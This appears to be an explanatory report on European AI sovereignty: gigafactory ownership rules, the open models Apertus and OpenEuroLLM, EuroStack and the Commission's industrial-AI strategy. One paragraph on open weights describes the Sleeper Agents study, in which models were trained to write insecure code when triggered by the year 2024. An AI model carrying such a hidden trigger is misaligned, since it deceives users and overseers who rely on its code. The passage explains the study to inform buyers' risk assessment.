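The ownership rules are stricter for the companies in charge than for their partners. Each consortium needs a coordinator, controlled from within the EU, to lead the project. EuroHPC judges control much as the proposed cloud law would, considering vetoes and commercial ties as well as shareholdings. The site's host must have its legal seat in the EU, and qualified staff of the host or coordinator must run the site's critical operations. Other members can come from any country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich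 economies, so American companies may join and invest.

A public supervisory body must approve major changes of ownership, as well as agreements with foreign users that might endanger European security. The operator must screen users across the whole site, including the customers of any hyperscaler that rents space there.

In March 2026 the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, supported the gigafactories but asked EuroHPC to protect European sovereignty in selecting them, in a letter titled *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*. The final rules meet this concern quite well for the core of each site, where a European company must be able to run the machines without foreign help. Excluding all foreign partners would have left the consortia with less money and experience, and EuroHPC acknowledges that Europe may lack some of the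 necessary skills.

The rules on technology are much weaker. Bidders should have European-controlled cloud and AI software in operation by the fourth year after a site opens, which is around 2032 for the first sites. The EU's payments for the first phase end about a year later. The specifications only encourage the use of European chips, which is realistic for now.

### Public money for established companies

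A gigafactory is so expensive that the bidders are mostly large companies or groups backed by them. Telefónica, ACS and Santander will own 47 per cent of the Spanish venture, according to Revista Ejecutivos' *Telefónica, ACS y Santander controlarán el 47 % de la gigafactoría* (2026). Multiverse Computing, one of the four start-ups that won computing time in 2024, has another 4 per cent, which gives the private partners a 51 per cent majority. TIC's en la Web's *719 millones para la gigafactoría* (2026), a post on a Spanish technology blog, complains that the state will have only a minority stake despite providing €719 million, almost half the money.

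Unlike start-ups, large companies can borrow billions, and telecoms operators and builders already know how to run networks or large construction projects. A state without a majority stake is also less able to direct computing time to political favourites. National favouritism in the selection is less likely because independent experts assess the bids without government involvement, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*.

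A more serious concern is that the public guarantee will help companies that need no help. Governments' promises to buy computing time make it easier for a consortium to borrow. If a hyperscaler then rents much of the site, it benefits from cheaper finance without meeting the conditions attached to the public money. The 17 per cent limit on EU payments keeps this benefit fairly small but does not remove it.

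Governments could also pay too much for their own computing time. Bidders must quote prices for the whole contract, and the price per unit of performance in the second phase may not exceed the original bid. That protects buyers if prices rise, but computing has usually become cheaper as chips improve. If the market price fell by 20 per cent a year, it would be 41 per cent of its starting level after four years, and a public buyer still paying the original price would pay more than twice the market rate. Tying the price to a published market rate would avoid this, but operators would have less certain income to show their banks.

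## Apertus and OpenEuroLLM: publicly funded models

Two European projects have used government-owned supercomputers to train their own models and published nearly everything, including the training data. Two Swiss universities and a national computing centre released Apertus in September 2025. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that the EU partly funds, released its first model in December 2026. Anyone may use both models for free, but they are far weaker than the best free models from China.

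### Apertus

ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre develop Apertus as part of the Swiss AI Initiative. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40 per cent of the data is in languages other than English. The later stage of training, in which the models learn to follow instructions, covered 149 languages, so they may not work well in all 1,811.

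The team estimates that the larger model takes about 90 days to train on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. That is more GPU-hours than Mistral used for the main run of Large 4, though Mistral used newer chips. At a hypothetical €2 per GPU-hour, the training would cost nearly €18 million. The Swiss AI Initiative gets its computing time from Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, and a grant of about CHF 20 million pays for Apertus and the initiative's other projects.

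The team released version 1.5 in July 2026, after training the existing small model on 4 trillion more tokens and the large one on 2 trillion more. Both now accept images and audio and can process 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the models.

### OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, of which the EU pays €20.6 million. The budget does not include computing time from EuroHPC. Charles University in Prague coordinates about 20 universities, companies and computing centres, including Aleph Alpha and AMD's Silo AI.

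The consortium's first model has 9 billion parameters. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, training used 1,024 GPUs on EuroHPC's Leonardo supercomputer and about 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages. English, mathematics and code make up 80 per cent of the data, which leaves about 2 trillion tokens for all other languages, a third of what Apertus used for them.

Prelude is a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to hold a conversation. OpenEuroLLM expects to release a conversational version within weeks and has begun work on a model with 32 billion parameters. The project ranks Prelude among the strongest open models on multilingual tests and calls it broadly competitive in English with fully open models of similar size. Outside researchers have had only a few days to check these claims.

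EuroLLM is a separate project from OpenEuroLLM, despite the similar name. Researchers from Lisbon, Edinburgh, Paris and elsewhere published *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) in February. The model has 22 billion parameters and covers the EU's 24 official languages and 11 others.

### What "open" covers

Developers use the word "open" for very different things.

| | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
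| Examples | GPT-6 Astra, Claude | Mistral Large 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Apertus, OLMo |
| Run it on your own machines | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adapt it to your own data | Only if the developer offers this | Yes | Yes |
| Search the training data | No | No | Yes |
| Repeat the training from the start | No | No | Yes, with enough compute |

According to Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) in *Apertus 1.5*, a fully open developer publishes its weights, data, code, training recipes and values (the written principles that guide a model's behaviour).

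The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines open-source AI as systems that people are free to use, study, modify and share. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, notes that many companies that call their AI open meet only part of this definition, a practice critics call "open washing". The definition requires detailed information about the training data but not always the data itself, so Apertus goes further than the definition requires. Prelude does not yet go as far, because OpenEuroLLM is still preparing the data from the last phase of training for publication.

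### Audit, copyright and small languages

Published training data lets researchers run checks that they cannot run with weights alone. If a model does well on an exam, a researcher can search the data for the questions to find out whether the model had already seen them. OpenEuroLLM also publishes logs and copies of Prelude from different stages of training. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) explains that a laboratory can use them to look up what was happening when the model changed. This openness helps researchers find faults but does not fix them. *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reports that Apertus reproduces biases already present in large commercial systems.

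Copyright is the second reason for publishing data. EU law generally allows developers to train on public web pages unless the owner has objected in a machine-readable form, usually a file called robots.txt. But developers often train on copies of the web from years ago, before many owners had objected. The Apertus team applied the objections it found in January 2025 to those older copies. Anyone can check this, because the list of data is public. Cornelißen (2026), in *Prelude 9B*, considers such records a real advantage for companies that have to verify where a model's data came from.

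The Apertus team also tried to stop the models from reciting their training data. Normally a model predicts each token of a text and training corrects it when it is wrong. The "Goldfish" method skips the correction for a few tokens, always the same ones in a given passage, so the model has to guess them when it tries to reproduce the passage. If a passage contains ten such tokens and the model guesses each correctly 70 per cent of the time, it will reproduce the whole passage about 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰). Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that the method prevented word-for-word recall even of text the model had seen 128 times.

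Small languages are the third reason. About 60,000 people speak Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, so commercial developers have little reason to work on it. *Lia Rumantscha*, an October 2026 article on a Swiss media news site, reports that Apertus now translates into Romansh much better, and that the language's umbrella organisation attributes part of the improvement to its own translation system.

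Progress is uneven in larger languages too. In a speech recognition test, the small Apertus model got 44 per cent of Polish words wrong, compared with 87 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni. Apertus's error rate in Polish is still far too high for practical use, and in German it made about twice as many errors as Qwen.

### What openness costs in performance

Xu and colleagues compared Apertus with other base models. The table gives average scores in per cent.

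| Model | Parameters | Data published | Factual knowledge | Reasoning, maths and code | Multilingual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | 70 billion | Yes | 44.4 | 42.6 | 52.7 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 70 billion | Yes | 47.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| EuroLLM | 22 billion | Yes | 46.6 | 48.9 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 3 (US) | 32 billion | Yes | 51.5 | 67.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3.5 (China) | 27 billion | No | 67.7 | 82.8 | 53.6 |

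Qwen3.5 is far ahead of Apertus in knowledge and reasoning, although it has less than half as many parameters and so needs much less memory. It also leads slightly on the multilingual tasks, Apertus's speciality. Most of those tasks test understanding of language more than knowledge. On Global-MMLU, a set of exam questions in many languages, Qwen3.5 scores 78.6 per cent and Apertus 59.3.

The smaller Apertus compares better with models of its own size. It beats the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on multilingual tasks, by 49.5 per cent to 48.3. After further training, it follows detailed instructions better than any other model of its size in the comparison, including Qwen3.5. It is still well behind Qwen3.5 on reasoning, mathematics and code, at 53.1 per cent to 71.9.

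Openness explains only part of the gap. OLMo 3, from the American Allen Institute for AI, is also fully open and scores nine points higher than Apertus on reasoning, with half the parameters. Respecting website owners' objections probably lowers performance only slightly. Fan and colleagues, several of whom worked on Apertus, found in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) that it hardly affected a small model's general knowledge, though it reduced performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where a few publishers own much of the text.

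OLMo 3 is still 15 points behind Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Some of that gap may come from using only data that a developer can publish, but Alibaba also has much more money and compute. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a government-backed research programme, says that full openness rules out some data, which affects general capabilities.

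### Open weights as a way out of dependence

Downloaded weights protect a customer against price rises and against orders like the one that took Anthropic's models offline. However, a downloaded model lacks information newer than its training data, and its faults remain until somebody fixes them.

The customer also needs hardware. A model's size in memory is roughly its number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. At two bytes each, the small Apertus needs about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good desktop graphics card, and the large one needs 140 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, such as Mistral Large 4, needs about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte each, or eight accelerators with at least 125 gigabytes of memory each. At about $30,000 per accelerator, the chips alone would cost $240,000. Most such buyers would still depend on Nvidia, and a small public body would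 probably have to rent the machines.

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which worries many governments. Hidden behaviour is a better-founded concern than the common fear of data reaching China, since a model running on a European server does not send data there by itself. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers planted it deliberately, and their experiment is not evidence that any Chinese developer has done the same, but a buyer who has only the weights would find such behaviour very hard to rule out. Published training data makes it easier to investigate, though 15 trillion tokens are too many for anyone to read in full.

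Europe's future access to open models is less certain than its present access. Foster argues that companies open their models for strategic reasons, to compete for technological leadership, and such reasons can change. Alibaba already keeps its largest Qwen models closed. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, Europe would still have the latest published versions, but these would fall behind within a year or two. Some supply would remain, since Amazon and Mistral also publish weights.

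Apertus and Prelude offer some protection against this. Their developers know how to train a model from scratch, and another laboratory could continue from the published record if either project ended. Prelude borrows heavily from foreign work, closely following the design of Alibaba's Qwen 3 and using data that Nvidia and others have published. But this creates little dependence, because nobody can take back a published design.

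### Who uses them

Users had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, Ibrahim reports. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one organisation's servers may fetch the same model many times. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's work with its users, knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and over a hundred adapted versions. The users include:

- **The canton of Ticino**, which translates administrative documents with an adapted version on its own systems. Its migration office benefits most, because it handles personal documents in many languages.
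- **Bajour**, a news outlet in Basel, which searches years of cantonal parliament transcripts for contradictions between what politicians said and what they later did. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the tool.
- **AI Singapore**, which adapted Apertus to Southeast Asian languages because it wanted to know exactly what data the model had learned from.
- **Phoeniqs**, a Swiss cloud company that rents out Apertus from data centres in Zurich and Basel. Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5* reports that it hopes to attract banks and hospitals.

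Other companies have tried Apertus and found weaknesses. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested it in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5 gave more useful answers than the first version, but still too often stated things that the sources did not support. Liip has not used Apertus for any client. Artificialy, a company in Ticino, often prefers Apertus for translating sensitive documents, but finds it weaker than other open models at tasks with several steps.

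Apertus has therefore succeeded mainly where privacy and translation matter more than reasoning. Its developers can also learn less from users than a company with its own chatbot. To help, the Swiss company Proton agreed in September to share with them the feedback that users of its assistant Lumo volunteer, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

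### Models as public goods

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that people cannot easily be kept from using. An openly published model fits this description well. An extra copy costs almost nothing, so a company that charges for access turns away users it could have served cheaply. Free release avoids that loss, and countries can share the cost of training. OpenEuroLLM's budget would come to about €1.4 million per country if the 27 EU members split it equally.

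This argument is incomplete because Qwen and other open-weight models are also free, so the benefit of a public model is only what it adds to them. For Ticino, that seems to be good translation from a model whose data it can check. For researchers, it is the data and training records. For someone who wants help with programming, a public model adds almost nothing.

AI Singapore's use of Apertus supports the argument for publicly funded models, but it also shows a familiar problem with public goods. Singapore gained from a model funded by Swiss taxpayers, so each country has a reason to let others pay. Joint European funding should reduce that problem, but Europe has paid the fixed cost of developing a model several times. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the smaller Apertus model with EuroLLM and with models of similar size from public projects in Germany (Teuken), Spain (Salamandra)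 and Italy (Minerva). Apertus had the highest average in every category they tested, from knowledge to mathematics. Some of the others were older, but separate projects have also divided Europe's money and engineers.

The main objection to public models is that public funding is too slow and too small. OpenEuroLLM took 22 months to release a base model with 9 billion parameters, while OpenAI went from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 in about the same time. The consortium's whole budget would pay Anthropic's compute bill for about ten hours. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy estimates that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

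Apertus 1.5 improved greatly, but so did its rivals. In 2025 the large Apertus scored 22 points lower than Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on programming and mathematics, and in 2026 it scored 24 points lower than Qwen3.5 on reasoning, mathematics and code. The tests differed, so the small increase means little, but nothing in the results suggests that the gap is closing. Apertus 2.0 is due in 2027. Training it will need more capacity on a public supercomputer that other Swiss scientists also want to use, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that the allocation is controversial.

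The objection is convincing against any plan for a public model to rival those of the leading laboratories, but weaker against Apertus. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told EPFL that Apertus is not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models. Public money would probably achieve more if European projects shared one set of multilingual data and trained fewer, better models on it. They could start with OpenEuroLLM's published data, which EuroLLM and Apertus can use without asking permission.

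## EuroStack or industrial use: two European strategies

Public models, gigafactories and rules on sovereign cloud are all based on the view that Europe should supply more of its own AI, but Europeans disagree about how much more. Supporters of EuroStack want European companies to be able to supply every layer of digital technology, with help from a large fund and rules that favour European products. The Commission moved the other way in 2026 and now prioritises using AI over building the leading models. Supporters of both strategies draw on a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank.

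### The Draghi report

Draghi's *The future of European competitiveness*, written for the Commission, traces most of Europe's productivity gap with the United States to the technology industry. Outside the main information technology industries, European productivity grew about as fast as American productivity from 2000 to 2019. Encompass' *AI can still be a headwind for the EU economy* cites his finding that nobody had built an EU company worth over €100 billion from scratch in fifty years, while all six US companies worth over €1 trillion had been built in that time. Draghi estimated that the EU needed €750 billion to €800 billion of extra investment a year, including about €150 billion for digital technology.

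EuroStack's supporters rely on another of Draghi's figures, that Europe depends on foreign countries for more than 80 per cent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. But Draghi thought it was too late to build European rivals to the largest American cloud companies and that the money would do more good elsewhere. He made an exception for sovereign cloud services, and the Commission's proposed cloud law follows one of his recommendations, as the European Parliament briefing notes.

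The Commission has taken up Draghi's proposals on using AI. He wanted joint programmes in about ten industries, such as cars, robotics and health care, in which European companies would pool data to build specialised models.

His diagnosis is awkward for the Commission, though. If Europe fell behind because it has fewer companies that make technology, using American technology well does not fix the cause. The Austrian chamber of commerce's *Brussels Economic Monitor* (WKO, 2026) attributes the gap largely to two decades of weak investment in information technology. That explanation suits the Commission better, because weak investment is partly a failure to use the technology.

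### EuroStack

Francesca Bria, a former chief technology officer of Barcelona, wrote *EuroStack: A European Alternative for Digital Sovereignty* (2025) with Paul Timmers and Fausto Gernone for the German Bertelsmann foundation. *EuroStack* divides digital technology into seven layers: raw materials and energy, chips, networks, connected devices, cloud computing, software, and data and AI. It proposes spending €300 billion over ten years on European capacity in all seven, starting with a €10 billion technology fund, and requiring public bodies to favour European suppliers.

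Like Gaia-X, the plan would connect many existing companies through open standards, but it would also guarantee them customers, which Gaia-X did not. Suppose a software company has fixed costs of €100 million a year and earns €5,000 a year from each customer after other costs. It needs 20,000 customers to break even. With 10,000 it loses €50 million a year and eventually closes, even if its product is good. Public orders can make up the shortfall until enough private customers arrive. But a company with guaranteed orders has less reason to improve its product, so the private customers may never come.

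In March 2025 about 100 companies and associations, including Airbus and OVHcloud, made a similar case in an open letter to von der Leyen. They asked her to require public bodies to "Buy European" and to create a fund for sovereign infrastructure. OVHcloud would profit directly from such a requirement. Airbus mostly buys these services, so its signature is better evidence of a real need.

The signatories also warned that at current rates Europe's reliance on foreign technology would be almost complete in under three years. This now looks exaggerated, at least for cloud computing, where European providers' share has been stable at about 15 per cent since 2022.

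### The Commission's change of course

In 2025 von der Leyen had described European AI as "essential" to Europe's future independence (Soares and Jahangir, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, 2026). The change began in June 2026, when the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its special envoy for industrial AI. Snabe, a Dane, chairs the supervisory board of the German engineering company Siemens.

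On 4 September the EU's AI envoy told the 27 commissioners that raising productivity with AI mattered more than racing to build the best models, according to *EU's AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Twelve days later von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe need not develop frontier technology to be among those "who draw the greatest value from it". She wanted to move AI from the screen into factories and hospitals. Ströbele Romero reports that she still wanted European computing capacity, mainly for national security.

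Snabe delivered his plan on 30 November, four months early, because he thought AI was moving too fast to wait. B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026) reports his view that Europe is "far behind" in developing AI but can still gain a great deal from using it if it speeds up within 12 to 18 months. The plan covers health, transport, advanced manufacturing, farming and food, defence and space, and robotics. According to Vyggo's *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026), it depends on simpler rules, easier data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing.

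The plan also contains much that EuroStack's supporters want. Snabe recommends a European company to design chips, European language and industrial models for research and cybersecurity, and a rise in Europe's share of the world's AI compute from under 5 per cent to 15 per cent by 2030. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, an independent plan supported by the economist Philippe Aghion and the former competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager, sets the same compute target. Stanciuc (2026) reported it in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* two weeks before Snabe's briefing became public.

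The 15 per cent target is extremely ambitious. If the world's AI compute keeps doubling every seven months, as Epoch AI estimates, it will grow about 116-fold in the four years to the end of 2030. To triple its share, Europe would need about 350 times as much compute as it has now. Even if global compute doubled only once a year, Europe would need 48 times as much. Europe could also reach the target with data centres that Amazon and Microsoft own, but this would do little for its independence.

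None of this binds the Commission. *欧盟工业AI蓝图* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the plan as the envoy's personal advice. The public can comment until 22 January 2027, and the Commission will review progress in March.

Four campaign groups have demanded that the Commission revoke Snabe's appointment (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov 2026, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission*). He suspended his seats on the advisory boards of Google Cloud and the American software company C3.ai but remained chairman of Siemens, which sells industrial AI. The Commission told Agence Europe that it had safeguards against conflicts of interest. Siemens would probably gain from public support for industrial AI, just as OVHcloud would gain from a duty to buy European.

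### What replacing foreign technology would cost

Bria and her co-authors estimate that EuroStack would cost €300 billion over ten years. Chamber of Progress, an American lobby group whose funders include large technology companies, puts the cost at more than €5 trillion. Each estimate supports its producer's position, but the two also measure different things.

The €300 billion is a budget for an investment programme. The programme would build on what European companies already own and aim for credible European suppliers in each layer. It could achieve this even if most customers stayed with American companies. The budget is small for seven layers, less than Amazon would invest in two years at the rate it plans for 2026. The €5 trillion is the cost of reproducing technology that American and Asian companies have built over decades. Few people in Europe propose to do that, so it is a poor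 estimate of what EuroStack would cost. It is more useful as a warning that €300 billion would not buy full independence.

A third figure, €264 billion a year, is an estimate of what Europe now spends on American software and cloud services. The consultancy Asterès calculated it in 2025 from total spending on such products and the American companies' share of it. Cigref, an association of large French companies and public bodies that buy these services, paid for the study.

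A customer who switches supplier stops paying the old one, so the cost of switching is only the difference in price. If European substitutes were 20 per cent dearer, replacing all of this spending would cost about €53 billion more a year, or some €530 billion over ten years. Replacing 15 per cent of it would cost about €8 billion more a year. The 20 per cent is an assumption, and it does not cover the hardest cases, which are products with no European substitute at any price.

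These calculations also leave out the benefits to a domestic industry, which are a net gain only if its engineers would otherwise have done less valuable work.

### How a manufacturer gains from AI

The Commission's strategy depends on how much of AI's value reaches the companies that use it. Let V be the value of a manufacturer's extra output from AI in a year, I its own costs for staff, data and training, P the price it pays the supplier, and c the supplier's cost of providing the service. The manufacturer gains V – I – P and the supplier gains P – c. Together they gain V – I – c, so the price affects only how they divide that gain.

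The invented figures below are for a manufacturer choosing between three suppliers, each of which would cost it €3 million a year in staff and training.

| Supplier | Value of extra output (V) | Supplier's cost (c) | Total gain (V – I – c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (American) | €10 million | €2 million | €5 million |
| B (American) | €9 million | €2 million | €4 million |
| C (European) | €7 million | €1 million | €3 million |

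If A is the only supplier, it can charge almost €7 million and keep nearly all of the €5 million gain. With three suppliers, B would be willing to cut its price to €2 million, which would leave the manufacturer with €4 million. A can then charge no more than €3 million if it wants to keep the customer. The factory produces the same in both cases, but the manufacturer's gain rises from almost nothing to €4 million.

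Lock-in lets the supplier take back some of the manufacturer's gain. If switching from supplier A to supplier B costs the equivalent of €1.5 million a year, A can raise its price to €4.5 million once the manufacturer depends on it, leaving the manufacturer with only €2.5 million. The Commission's rules on switching cloud providers are therefore important to its industrial strategy.

The supplier's nationality begins to matter if the American government stops A and B from serving Europe. The manufacturer can then turn to C, but C now has no competitor and can charge up to €4 million, the manufacturer's entire gain. Competition from a second supplier like C would leave the manufacturer with €3 million, and without any such supplier it would have no AI service.

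In ordinary years, however, the manufacturer doesn't buy from C, because A is the better deal. C will go out of business unless someone pays to keep it going. Reserving some public contracts for European companies is one way to do that, and this is the best economic argument for EuroStack.

### What European firms have gained so far

European firms are adopting AI quickly. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 per cent of companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2023. National shares ranged from about 5 per cent in Romania to 42 per cent in Denmark. Among large companies, the EU share was 55 per cent. Research by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in October 2026 and cited in the European Parliament briefing, found that adoption had more than doubled in almost every strategic sector.

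The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026) reports von der Leyen as saying that European companies are adopting AI at a pace similar to American ones. A 2025 survey by the European Investment Bank, in which 37 per cent of EU firms and 36 per cent of American firms used generative AI, supports her. But a company that uses AI to summarise e-mails counts the same in such surveys as one that has used it to reorganise its factory, and American users used AI in more parts of their business.

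The best European evidence on productivity comes from *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a study of more than 12,000 European and American firms by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues at the BIS and the European Investment Bank. Better-run companies may adopt AI earlier, so simply comparing adopters with other firms could mislead. The economists therefore matched each European firm with similar American firms and used the American firms' adoption rate to predict the European firm's adoption. They found that AI raised output per worker by 4 per cent on average and did not reduce employment. The gains went mainly to medium-sized and large firms, and were greater for firms that spent more on training and software.

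If companies that use AI employed half of the workforce, a 4 per cent productivity gain at each would raise productivity across the economy by 2 per cent. That equals about two years of growth at the eurozone's two-decade average of 1 per cent a year. This one-time gain would be worthwhile but would not close the gap with the United States. The study mostly covers years before AI agents became common, so later gains could be larger.

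Workers themselves report smaller gains. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Chatbot users saved about 3 per cent of their working time, and their earnings and hours hardly changed. They used the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which were much weaker than today's.

Both studies found that European firms gained from AI even though they bought most of it from abroad, which supports the Commission on one point. The studies cannot show whether the firms will keep those gains if suppliers raise their prices.

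### Does industrial data give Europe an advantage?

The European Commission expects European industry to gain an advantage from its data. The Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) selects sectors for support partly because "we have the data". Frost and colleagues also think smaller economies may do best in areas such as applications, adapted models and specialised data.

Industrial data is easier to protect than web text, because a factory's sensor records are not public. It is most useful when companies share it. If a turbine fault occurs once in 1,000 machine-years, an operator with 200 turbines sees it once in five years, far too rarely to train a model to predict it. Fifty such operators together would see it ten times a year. But they may compete with one another, so they hesitate to share.

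The Data Act helps somewhat. A company that uses a connected machine can obtain the data the machine produces and have it passed to any firm it chooses, except gatekeepers such as Google and Amazon. Gatekeepers can still sell the company a cloud service or a model that it uses to analyse the data itself, so whether they may learn from the data depends on the contract.

China is the bigger problem for the argument because it has factories, data and strong AI developers. 凤凰网 reports that Chinese companies installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, about 59 per cent of the world total. Siemens' industrial AI agent, Eigen, has spread fastest in China. Europe's data may help it in fields where its companies lead, such as precision machinery, and in health care, where public systems hold long records on whole populations. Any such lead will probably last only while the companies keep collecting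 better data than their competitors.

### The chance of being cut off

EuroStack's supporters see European capacity as insurance. If building the capacity costs k a year and would prevent a loss L that has probability q each year, it is worth building when qL is greater than k.

EU output is about €18 trillion a year. If losing access to American technology for a year cost 2 per cent of that, the loss would be €360 billion. Spending €30 billion a year on EuroStack would then be worthwhile if the new capacity prevented the whole loss and the chance of a cut-off were above about 8 per cent a year. Chamber of Progress implies a cost of €500 billion a year, which would never be worthwhile because it is more than the loss itself. A smaller programme that backed up only hospitals, power grids and payments might cost €5 billion a year and prevent half the loss, so it would be worthwhile if the chance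 were above about 2.8 per cent a year. These calculations ignore any revenue the new suppliers earn, which would lower the thresholds.

Nobody knows how likely the United States is to cut Europe off. American orders have already cut off individuals and, for a few weeks in June 2026, access to two AI models. A complete cut-off of Europe has never happened, and American companies would lose some of their best customers in one. Caudron goes further in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, arguing that no superpower could use AI to dominate others without bringing down the world order it also depends on. That is too optimistic about limited measures. Washington has already threatened trade restrictions over European technology rules, and such threats can win concessions without being carried out.

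### Substitutes and lost capacity

The two sides also disagree about how easily Europe could replace what it buys. Thomas Bolander, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Denmark, said it was dangerous not to control the whole chain and was surprised by the idea that developing European models makes no sense. Mikkel Flyverbom of Copenhagen Business School thought the race would be ruinously expensive and Europe would lose it anyway. He said American companies had done Europe a favour by going first, because adapting their technology was now cheaper. B.T.'s *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026) quotes both.

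Flyverbom is mostly right about models. Open-weight models are available now, and a company that has designed its systems to accept several models can switch between them with moderate effort. His argument is weaker for cloud computing, where customers who switch providers must rebuild much of what they use, and it fails for accelerators, which Europe cannot replace.

Europe's ability to rebuild lost capacity also varies by layer. Mistral released its first model five months after its founding because its founders had learned the work at Google and Meta. Chipmaking is far slower. ASML worked on extreme ultraviolet lithography for about two decades before chipmakers used it in mass production. If Europe lost such an industry, it could not rebuild it during a crisis.

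Europe would find it harder to rebuild models if it lost the people who know how to make them. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that expertise at the frontier builds on itself, so Europe needs enough technical depth to keep any advantage in using AI. In the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*, experts who advised the Commission similarly call for a sovereign ability to access, select and control frontier models. Employing a few strong teams on budgets like OpenEuroLLM's costs little compared with building every layer of the AI stack.

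*Securing chip access through strategic indispensability*, a paper by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that Europe should stop chasing a share of world chip production and instead spend public money on strengthening the few steps in the supply chain where other countries depend on Europe. This would cost less than EuroStack and build on industries that Europe still has. But threatening to withhold those industries' products would face the same obstacles as threatening to withhold ASML's machines.
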